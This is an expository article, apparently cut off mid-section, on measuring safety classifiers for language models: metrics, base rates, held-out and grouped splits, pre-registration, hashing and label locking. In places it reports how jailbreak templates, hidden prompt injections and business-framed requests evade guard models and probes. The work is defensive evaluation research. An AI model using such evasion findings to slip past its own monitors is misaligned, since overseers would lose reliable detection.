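# Pre-registration, held-out test splits and validity gates in the evaluation of safety classifiers

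## What a reported safety-classifier score consists of

A safety classifier labels a prompt, a language model's answer or the model's internal activity as harmful or not. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and agents, mostly to block dangerous requests or refer them for further review. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as a long-standing "primary layer of defense" for large language models. A classifier's reported score usually consists of two numbers, the share of harmful items it catches and the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Developers rely on these numbers when deciding what to release and with which safeguards.

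Three practices help make a safety classifier's reported score trustworthy. A held-out test split is a set of labelled items that nobody used while building the classifier. Pre-registration is a dated plan of the analysis, written before anyone has seen a result. A validity gate is a check, with a pass mark set in advance, that the measurement must meet before anyone reports the score. To see what each practice protects against, we need to look at the parts that make up the score.

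### Guard models, prompted judges and probes

A guard model is a language model that its developers have trained further on labelled examples so that it classifies text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a typical family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and more than 1.19 million training samples, which answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". OpenAI points out that a classifier trained in the traditional way never sees the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from the examples, so that a change of policy means retraining. (Qwen3Guard is a halfway case, since its prompt contains the policy too.)

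The second form is a general language model instructed to act as a judge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe appending the text to a fixed detection prompt, sending it to the model and parsing the reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a related model, fine-tuned to apply whatever written policy a developer supplies at run time. OpenAI recommends it where a harm is new or labelled examples are few, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. A prompted judge's score applies to the model with one particular prompt, because changing the wording can change the results greatly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested one model with four judge prompts on indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document for an AI agent to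 read. Across the four prompts, the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

A probe is much smaller, often just a weighted sum, and is trained on activations that the guarded model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against some 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. But probes can miss harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple averaging probe on short prompts, and it missed about 14% of short cyberattack requests and 99% of those placed inside very long prompts. More elaborate probes did far better. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran all three forms on one test set. Their better probes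 scored between two fine-tuned classifiers that used roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model.

Developers also chain these forms together. In the production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned guard model. To interpret a score for such a system, a reader needs to know whether it measures the probe or the whole chain.

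### One table of counts

Suppose somebody tests a classifier on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. It catches 450 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 25 of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Benign | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

Nearly every figure in a classifier paper is a ratio of cells in a table like this one.

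| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true positive rate) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 450/500 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | share of benign items that the classifier flags | 25/500 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 450/475 = 94.7% |
| Accuracy | share of all items with the right verdict | 925/1,000 = 92.5% |
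| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 900/975 = 92.3% |

Most verdicts come from a score, and the classifier flags an item when its score is above a threshold. Probes produce a score directly. If a guard model answers in words, one can usually compute a score from the numbers (logits) it assigns to the two possible answers. *FlexGuard* (2026) computes it as exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)) and picks the threshold on validation data. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 5% describes the classifier at only one threshold.

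AUC, the area under that curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It cannot be calculated from the counts above, which cover only one threshold. A classifier with a high AUC may still perform poorly at the threshold a developer uses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider the ordinary AUC unreliable at the low false-alarm rates that decide whether a classifier is usable, so they measure the area between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar gap with a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Qwen3Guard had the highest average area of the guard models compared, but on two prompt benchmarks its F1 at the operating threshold was lower than a rival's.

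Choosing a threshold means judging how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error on validation data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a benign question about cybersecurity 2. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

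### When harmful prompts are rare

Half of the prompts in the invented test are harmful. The harmful share of real traffic is far smaller, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treat it as negligible when they calculate running costs. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the same classifier screens a million prompts. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, but it also flags 5% of the 999,000 benign ones, or 49,950. Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct.

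*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, gives the general formula. With π for the harmful share,

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

At π = 0.5 this gives 94.7%, and at π = 0.001 it gives 1.8%. The classifier has not changed at all.

People consistently misjudge how base rates affect the meaning of a positive result. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 5% false positives, and recommends counting people instead of multiplying percentages. About 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one, so a positive result means illness in about 1 case in 51. (The paper mistakenly prints this fraction as 50/(50+1), which is the share of positive results that are false.) In computer security the point goes back to Stefan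 Axelsson, who argued in 2000 that an intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that the field still had no clear idea of what "low" entails.

Accuracy is even more misleading than precision. On the million prompts, the example classifier is 95.0% accurate, while a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. This is roughly why guard-model papers prefer F1 on the unsafe class; *CHILLGuard* (2026) gives as its reason that accuracy misleads on unbalanced data. But F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it also changes with the share of harmful prompts. The example classifier's F1 falls from 92.3% on the balanced test to 3.5% on the million prompts. F1 scores from benchmarks with different mixtures of harmful and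 benign prompts are therefore not comparable, and they don't predict F1 in use. Detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same across mixtures, as long as the kinds of harmful and benign prompts don't change.

Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm blocks a user, a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic, which shows roughly how low the rate has to be in such systems. If the classifier is the first stage of a cascade, where an alarm only sends the input to a better classifier, a 5% false-alarm rate would be quite ordinary.

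### One item on its way through the harness

A test harness, which is all the software between the stored test items and the reported score, produces the counts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a general-purpose open-source framework for testing language models, divides the work into a dataset, a solver that gets an answer for each item, and a scorer that grades the answer and feeds the final metrics. In practice there are more steps. Suppose one of the 500 benign prompts is "how to kill a mosquito", which *Safety Reconstructed* cites as an example of harmless text that contains alarming words.

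1. The harness loads the record and copies its text and label into its own fields. Datasets code their labels differently (a 1 may stand for harmful in one file and for safe in the next), so a programmer has written a conversion.
2. It wraps the text in the format that the classifier expects. For Qwen3Guard this includes the task, the policy, the harm categories and the required form of the answer. For a probe the harness must instead pick a layer and a position in the text to read from. Fomin's probe caught 43% of the items in one set of harmful requests when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% a few tokens later. Long items may lose their end here: Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut theirs at 20,000 tokens for part of their analysis.
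3. It runs the classifier on the result. A remote call may time out, or come back with an error message or half a reply.
4. It searches the reply for a verdict. If it finds none it still has to record something, and what it then records is the default label.
5. It turns the verdict into "flagged" or "not flagged", by comparing a score with the threshold or by sorting three labels into two.
6. It compares this with the stored label and adds one to a cell of the table. The mosquito prompt joins the 475 or the 25.
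7. It adds up and divides, and if there are several datasets it averages over them, giving equal weight either to each item or to each dataset.

Only step 3 involves the classifier. The other six steps are ordinary code and choices, and a score such as "90% detection, 5% false alarms" results from all seven.

### Three ways to be misled

A reported score may be too good because the classifier, or the people tuning it, had some access to the test items. This is called leakage, and it can happen without training on the test set. For one comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers and chose the weight for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. They disclose this and report that equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair, so the harm there is probably small. Kramár and colleagues show how much such a choice can matter. They trained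 each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The start that did best on the test data often scored much better there, but picking it would have raised the reported performance without improving the probe.

The remedy is to score the classifier on a held-out split and choose thresholds and other settings on a separate calibration split. This does not show whether the test items resemble anything outside the test. Fomin's probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out items from the datasets it was trained on, but 0.912 when he held out each dataset entirely. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Some researchers now report only results on entirely held-out datasets, as *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) does for its probes.

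Even with an uncontaminated test split, a score can be inflated if researchers choose the analysis after seeing the results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does this openly. The label "controversial" can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the headline F1 for English prompts uses whichever mode scored higher on each of seven benchmarks. This gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0. In the same table, the average is 86.2 using strict mode throughout and 86.3 using loose mode, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model with a single mode. The practice has some justification, because the benchmarks draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places and an operator would choose the mode that fits the local policy. However, the operator would have to choose without knowing the correct labels. *Exstill* (2026) follows the same convention but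 also reports the share of harmless prompts flagged.

Pre-registration removes this freedom, or at least makes its use visible. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from the study of market prices. The researchers wrote down beforehand that they would claim a fast effect if their index was 0.30 or more and would not claim one if it was 0.15 or less. The index came out at 0.068, so they dropped the claim, and they admitted that they had been tempted to relax the threshold. A registered plan does not guarantee a good measurement, because a team can follow its plan exactly and still use leaked items or a broken harness.

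A reported score also depends on the evaluation harness, which may not have measured what it was thought to measure. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) examined 13 automated checks on the output of a deployed AI agent and found that the system recorded skipped checks as passes. As a result, even a perfect check that needed a running build could catch at most about 84% of broken builds. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a detector that was supposed to switch on a correction to a language model. The detector showed no problems in calibration but fired on none of the 2,400 held-out outputs it was meant to detect. Without an audit planned in advance, this result would have looked like evidence that the correction has no effect.

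Validity gates are meant to catch faults in the measurement. One might require, before anybody looks at the score, that the harness found a readable verdict for nearly every item and that a few prompts with unambiguous labels were classified correctly. Because these gates test only the measurement, a harness can pass all of them and still report 90% for a classifier that memorised the test prompts in training.

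## Building and freezing the test split

A team has to protect against memorised test prompts through the way it builds its test split. It first decides which population the score should describe. It then collects and labels items, removes near-duplicates and divides the collection by group. After that, it sets the threshold on a calibration split, records a hash of the test items and locks the labels. The order matters because mistakes are hard to repair once the team has seen a score.

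### How test information leaks

Leakage affected research long before safety classifiers existed. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of it from 17 research fields, affecting roughly 300 papers. They sorted the cases into three groups. In the first, the training and test data overlap or share a processing step that should have been separate. In the second, the model uses a feature it should not have, such as a proxy for the answer. In the third, the test data come from a different population than the one the researchers draw conclusions about.

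Data leakage and unrepresentative test data can both make a safety classifier's test results misleading. A guard model's training data may include the public benchmark later used to test it. A probe may learn to treat text formatted like an email as benign because every email in its training data was benign. A test built from 2023 jailbreaks may be a poor measure of how well a classifier detects attacks from 2026. An engineer can also leak test information by reading the test prompts a judge misclassified and then rewording the judge's instructions.

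### Choosing the population

The team should write down, in a sentence or two, which traffic the score is meant to describe. For the invented test of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, this could be "single English prompts to a general chatbot, as users sent them in September 2026, with harm defined by version 3 of our policy". The benign half needs as much care as the harmful half. The judge prompt with the 18.9% false-alarm rate in Fomin's comparison cast the model as a security analyst. With that prompt, the model flagged 40.6% of the items from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91.1% of the benign emails from BIPIA, a prompt-injection benchmark. The 18.9% figure is therefore almost useless to somebody who wants to screen email for an AI agent.

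The description also determines how to split the data. If the classifier will handle traffic like last month's, a random sample of last month's traffic is a fair test. If it will encounter kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, the test has to include attacks of that sort.

### Collecting and labelling

Labellers need the written policy and should not see the classifier's verdicts. At least two people should label each item independently, so that the team can report how far they agree. The usual measure is kappa,

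κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 95% observed agreement gives κ = 0.9. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, report 0.786 for three people who labelled chatbot answers to jailbreak attacks. This corresponds to disagreement on about one item in ten. A classifier that scored 97% against one of those people's labels would be agreeing with that person more often than the other two did, which should make a reader suspicious.

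Dropping the items on which labellers disagree makes the test easier. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), a benchmark for sorting social-media-style posts into categories, has one split filtered to be easier and another filtered to be harder. Its core split accepts a post only if three language models all give it the intended label. Its "hard sarcasm" split starts from posts that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misclassified. GPT-3.5 Turbo would score badly on this second split because of how the posts were chosen, so its low score would not be evidence of overfitting. Both filters are useful, but each changes the population that the score describes. For a safety classifier, it is probably best to keep the disputed items, mark them, and report the score with and without them.

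Each item's metadata should also include its dataset, author, date, conversation and, for an attack, the template it was built from, because the data can't be split properly without these fields.

### Removing near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing texts after standardizing case and spacing. Finding near-copies requires a similarity score, such as the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common, or the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers). Someone then has to read pairs near the chosen cut-off score to check that it is sensible. An audit of the public datasets that Fomin combined found that 10.5% of the samples were exact duplicates across datasets. All of these were benign, mostly stock instructions and email headers.

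Some near-duplicates are deliberate. Test designers might pair "how to kill a mosquito" with a harmful request that differs by one word, to check whether the classifier considers more than the verb. A deduplication script would delete one of the two. It is better to keep both and put them on the same side of the split.

This step only works on data that the team can see. Developers often don't publish a guard model's training data. In those cases, an outside evaluator cannot rule out overlap with any public benchmark, and the only real protection is to use new prompts.

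### Splitting by group

The common way to split is by row, which means shuffling all items and putting some share of them in the test split. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) presents a method for restoring refusals in fine-tuned models. The paper shuffles each of 15 public benchmarks with a shared random seed, divides it about 60:40, fits the method on one part and reports results on the other. It states this procedure openly, and no test prompt is in the fitting data. But for every test prompt, the fitting data includes other prompts from the same benchmark, with the same authors and style.

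Putting related examples in both the training and test sets can raise scores even in ordinary language tasks. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, compared part-of-speech taggers on *Wall Street Journal* text. In the customary split, which keeps whole sections of the corpus together, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the test set. Shuffling by sentence would spread those fifteen occurrences across both sets. Gorman and Bedrick found slightly higher accuracy on shuffled splits and suspected this was the reason. Passages from the same conversation are also correlated, so *GEMCo* (2026), a study of synthetic counselling data, kept each conversation whole when it repeatedly split 124 real conversations into halves to measure how much real data vary between samples.

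The unit to assign is therefore the whole group, which may be a conversation, an author, a dataset or an attack family. This is harder when an item belongs to two groups at once. *LibriConvo* (2025), a set of 1,496 simulated two-person conversations, was meant to have no speaker in more than one split. Assigning the 830 speakers at random would often have put the two speakers in a conversation in different splits, so *LibriConvo* took the pairings into account and came close to the intended 80:10:10 division.

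Jailbreaks have this structure too, because an attacker wraps a harmful request in a reusable template. Suppose a team combines 20 templates with 50 requests to make 1,000 prompts. Any split that uses all 1,000 will have templates or requests that appear in both the training and test data. To avoid this, the team can hold out 5 templates and 10 requests. The test split is then the 50 prompts that combine a held-out template with a held-out request, and the training data are the 600 prompts that use neither. The other 350 prompts are discarded. This is wasteful, but a test on them would mix the ability to recognise a familiar request in a new template with the ability to recognise a familiar template around a new request.

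### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much the choice of group matters. Fomin combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples include blunt harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary questions and emails. The main classifier was a logistic-regression probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

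Fomin scored it in three ways. Five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all samples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, gave an AUC of 0.996. The official test splits, which six of the datasets provide, gave 0.997. Leave-one-dataset-out tests on each dataset after training on all the others. This took 17 rounds, because Fomin merged two password datasets that used the same system prompt. Pooling the predictions from all 17 rounds gave the AUC of 0.912 mentioned earlier.

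| Model that supplies the activations | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures must be slightly off.) The four probes score almost the same in cross-validation but very differently on a dataset they weren't trained on. Results on individual datasets vary even more. A probe trained without InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, caught 98.9% of those attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

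The pooled AUC ranks scores from 17 separately trained probes together, so differences in the probes' scales can lower it even if each probe ranks its own items well. Those differences cannot fully explain the drop, because accuracy within single datasets also fell, from 99.5% to 79.4% on the password attacks and from 99.2% to 82.6% on Enron emails. Fomin expects the gap to widen without the benign duplicates, which meant that a "missing" dataset was not entirely missing.

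According to Fomin, the score falls because the probe partly learns to recognise datasets. Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so anything that identifies one of these eleven also reveals the label. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset a sample came from, was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts.

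Fomin acknowledges that the evidence that this shortcut causes the gap is weaker. Removing the 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets lowered leave-one-dataset-out accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carry information about harm. On five datasets that contain both classes in reasonable proportions, the gap was still 12.5 points. Part of the gap may arise because the datasets differ in the attacks they contain and in where the line between malicious and benign falls, so an unfamiliar dataset is to some extent a different task. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

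Holding out a whole attack category is stricter than holding out individual datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, and a probe tested on one of them has usually trained on the other. When Fomin held out the whole category, accuracy on it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the change was about one point. A team that wants to make claims about new categories of attack therefore has to hold out whole categories, though this still doesn't test the classifier against attackers who adapt to it.

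### Ten guard models on new prompts

Leave-one-dataset-out requires retraining, which an outside evaluator of a finished guard model usually cannot do. The evaluator can write new prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the full set (85.3%), but its accuracy on the new prompts was only 33.8%.

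Young puts the drop at 57.2 points, although 85.3 minus 33.8 is 51.5. The paper's tables resolve this. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts, and 91.0 minus 33.8 is 57.2. The 85.3% is the weighted average of the two parts. The larger figure is the right one to use, since the full set already contains the new prompts. (The table of sources has a real slip: its rows add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the printed total. The printed totals of 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts do fit the reported accuracies.)

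A more serious problem is that the two parts have different proportions of benign and harmful prompts. The public part has 500 benign prompts, while the new part has only 10. A model that rarely flags anything gets those 500 right and so scores well on the public part, even if it misses attacks. Young's figures are enough to estimate detection rates on the harmful prompts alone. The estimates below are ranges because the paper does not give separate results for the ten new benign prompts.

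| Guard model | Young's gap in accuracy | Detection, public prompts | Detection, new prompts | False alarms, all benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |

The fall is real for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B, but it disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both parts. Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the model that generalises best. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard-8B but also flagged a third of the benign ones, so its result may be due more to a low threshold than to a better ability to recognise harm.

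Young suggests that Qwen3Guard-8B fell because it had overfitted to the style of public benchmarks or because the benchmark prompts themselves were in its training data (contamination), but concedes that the study cannot prove contamination. I would add that the new prompts may be harder, because Young wrote them with professional framings that hide the intent. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency, while one of the new ones comes from somebody who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. Averaged over all models, the error rate on the 28 business-framed prompts was 96.8%, and even the best model caught only a quarter of them. The models come from several organisations with different training data, so shared failure on this scale suggests difficulty more than contamination. Some readers may also doubt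 that the vendor question is harmful, even though Young's annotators agreed closely (κ = 0.89).

Two new sets of prompts could separate the explanations. If performance dropped on new prompts as blunt as the public ones, that would suggest contamination rather than difficulty. A drop on prompts that look different but that people find just as easy to judge would suggest overfitting to style. Young's study has neither set, but it does show that 91% on public prompts was a poor guide to how the model handles disguised business requests, which is reason enough to test on new material.

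### Setting the threshold on a calibration split

Suppose a developer wants a false-alarm rate of 1% and has 500 benign test prompts. The developer sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest, so that five prompts score above it. The observed false-alarm rate is then exactly 1%, but it gives no information about the classifier, because the developer chose the threshold to produce that rate. A classifier that assigned scores at random would also get 1%.

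The false-alarm rate on new prompts will be different. If no two scores are equal, it averages 6/501, or 1.2%, and in nine cases out of ten it lies between roughly 0.5% and 2.1%. The detection rate at that threshold is still informative, but nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on new prompts at the same threshold.

A calibration split fixes this. The developer finds the threshold on separate benign prompts, writes it down, and applies it unchanged to the test split. If 9 of the 500 test prompts now exceed it, the false-alarm rate is 1.8%, and 1.8% goes into the report. Moving the threshold at this point would turn the test split into a second calibration split. (Matching thresholds on the test data is acceptable for comparing two classifiers at the same false-alarm rate, provided that the report presents that rate as chosen.)

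The calibration prompts should come from the population the team wrote down at the start. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and 17.4% of the Enron emails. A threshold tuned on everyday instructions would not work for emails. The calibration split also has to share no groups with the test split, for the same reasons that the training data can't.

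Every other setting belongs there too, including the wording of a judge's prompt, the layer a probe reads from and the choice between strict and loose labels. When comparing four models, however, Fomin picked each model's layer and token position by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the leave-one-dataset-out figures are probably a little too high themselves, and the true gaps a little larger.

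### Hashing the item list

Once the test split is final, the team needs a way to show later that it has not changed. A cryptographic hash function can provide this by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string.

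The team can publish the test file's hash and keep the prompts private. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash in a second, and a match shows that it is the exact file the team hashed. The file should contain each item's identifier, exact text, label and group, because a hash of the identifiers alone would not reveal an edited prompt or a changed label. The team should also fix the item order and text encoding, since even a different line ending changes the hash.

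A hash doesn't show how good the test items are or who has read them. It also doesn't show when the team made the file, which takes an outside timestamp. A team could hash five candidate splits, score the classifier on all of them and publish the one with the best score, so the hash has to be public before the team first scores the classifier.

Many projects record a random seed instead. A seed regenerates the split only if the source data and the software are unchanged, and a hash can confirm that they are. *SafeClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, publishes its seed, its split files and a count of the overlap between splits. Its "challenge" and "representative" splits have 600 tasks each and share 114. A developer who tuned a threshold on one and reported results on the other would have tuned on 19% of the test items.

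### Locking the labels

Any test split of reasonable size contains wrong labels, and people usually find them by looking at the classifier's errors. Correcting labels found this way can only raise the score.

In *CourtGuard*, two language-model agents argue over whether a chatbot's answer violates a written policy, and a third agent decides. Suleymanov and colleagues looked at cases where their system disagreed with the human labels in existing benchmarks. They found answers that the labellers had marked safe but the system had flagged, including one that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes. They suggest that the system could be used to audit benchmark labels. Both of the corrections they describe in detail change "safe" to "unsafe", which matches the system's verdict. They do not seem to have rescored the benchmarks with the new labels, since they remark that following the policy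 strictly may lower their system's score against noisy labels.

Each correction may well be right, but rescoring the classifier with them would be a mistake. The invented classifier disagrees with the labels on 75 items, 50 misses and 25 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks only these and finds 20 wrong labels, 10 among the misses and 10 among the false alarms. Rescoring turns all 20 errors into correct verdicts. But suppose that 18 of the 925 items on which classifier and label agree also have wrong labels, 9 labelled positive and 9 labelled negative. The classifier is wrong on those items too, but they still count as correct because nobody has checked them.

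| Labels | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 450/500 = 90.0% | 25/500 = 5.0% |
| Corrected only where the classifier disagreed | 460/500 = 92.0% | 15/500 = 3.0% |
| Corrected everywhere | 451/500 = 90.2% | 24/500 = 4.8% |

The partial correction appears to cut false alarms by 40%, but the full correction removes nearly all of that gain. Reviewing only the disagreements can turn errors into successes but never the reverse, so it raises every classifier's score, even a bad one's.

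Whether a label is wrong also depends on which policy is applied. *CourtGuard* retrieves passages from policy documents that include a safety standard by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and it cites the same standard in its corrections. The original labellers may have followed other rules, in which case some of the "errors" are differences of policy. Suleymanov and colleagues similarly attribute the strong result of a rival model, gpt-oss-safeguard, on their own human-labelled set to its prompt, which follows the MLCommons categories that their annotators also used.

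Evaluators should lock the labels before the first run and correct them only by a rule that doesn't depend on the classifier's verdicts. Reviewers can recheck every item, or a random sample, without seeing the classifier's answers. If they only have time to recheck the items where the classifier disagreed with the label, they should add a random sample of the items where it agreed and use it to estimate how many label errors remain among those items. Correcting labels creates a new version of the test split with a new hash, and the report should give the score on both the original and corrected versions.

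### Fixed, random and fresh splits

This procedure assumes that a single frozen split is desirable, which researchers in language processing have disputed. Gorman and Bedrick took nine part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result of its time on the same standard split. Three did not compile or run, and the other six ranked as published on that split. They then retrained and tested the six on twenty random splits of the same corpus. Most differences persisted, but one published improvement did not. The Stanford tagger beat the LAPOS tagger on the standard split but was significantly better on only one of the twenty random splits. On a re-annotated version of the corpus, it was never significantly better and did worse on fourteen of the twenty. Gorman and Bedrick suggested that the field had gradually fitted its systems to one test set, and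 they recommended random splits for comparing systems.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) replied that random splits are too optimistic as well. The study covered seven tasks and compared scores from several ways of splitting a dataset with scores on newly sampled data of the same kind, such as articles from another newspaper or tweets from the following day. Random splits overstated performance on every task. On one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but 45% fewer on new samples. Random splits could also lead to choosing the wrong system. Removing one component from a tagger lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.2% on random splits, but raised it from 92.7% to 93.0% on new text.

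Søgaard and colleagues also tried splits deliberately biased to make the test harder, for instance by training on short sentences and testing on long ones, or by choosing a test set as unlike the training data as possible. The results were closer to those on new data but still too optimistic on more than half of the tasks. They therefore recommend using several independent test sets or, where that is impossible, several biased splits.

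I think Søgaard and colleagues have the stronger argument for safety classifiers, and Fomin's results agree with theirs, but their paper and Gorman and Bedrick's partly address different questions. Random splits show whether a ranking depends on which items landed in the test set. They cannot show what happens when the source of the items changes, because every random split has the same sources in training and test. They also require retraining each time, which Gorman and Bedrick admit was demanding for their largest tagger. For a finished guard model, reshuffling the test items only resamples the same prompts.

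Unlike random splits, a fixed split lets different teams compare classifiers on identical items and prevents anyone from redrawing the split until they get a favourable one. However, it becomes less reliable as people keep using it. It is therefore sensible to freeze one grouped split for the main score and periodically collect a fresh set from the same population defined in writing, with the same labelling rules and its own hash. If the classifier scores 90% on the old set and 75% on the new one, either the traffic has changed or the old score was too high. Retesting an older, unchanged classifier on both sets can help to tell which.

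## How repeated use and small samples distort a held-out score

A frozen split loses some of its value each time somebody uses it to make a choice. Every score is partly luck, because another 500 harmful prompts from the same population would have given a slightly different number. A team that tries many classifiers and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep one whose score was raised by luck.

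### The best of twenty equal classifiers

Suppose twenty classifiers would each catch exactly 90% of harmful prompts in the long run. A team scores all twenty on the same 500 harmful prompts and reports the highest detection rate. Calculating the average error in that reported rate takes four steps.

1. Each prompt has a 0.9 chance of being a catch, so the number caught has a variance of 500 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 45 and a standard deviation of 6.7 prompts. Dividing by 500 gives a standard error of 1.34 points.
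2. Each classifier's score is therefore roughly 90% + 1.34z, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution.
3. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the chance that all twenty draws fall below x is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. This reaches one half at x = 1.82. The average of the largest draw is slightly higher, 1.87.
4. 1.87 × 1.34 = 2.5 points.

On average, the top-scoring classifier appears to catch 92.5% but would catch 90% of new prompts. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of classifiers compared, from about 1.6 points for five to 3.4 for a hundred and 4.3 for a thousand.

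In practice the errors are rarely independent. Twenty wordings of one judge prompt will miss many of the same items, so their scores rise and fall together and chance inflates the winning score less. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 1.25 points. Selection also inflates the score less when one candidate is far better than the rest, because that candidate would win on almost any sample.

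### When each score shapes the next candidate

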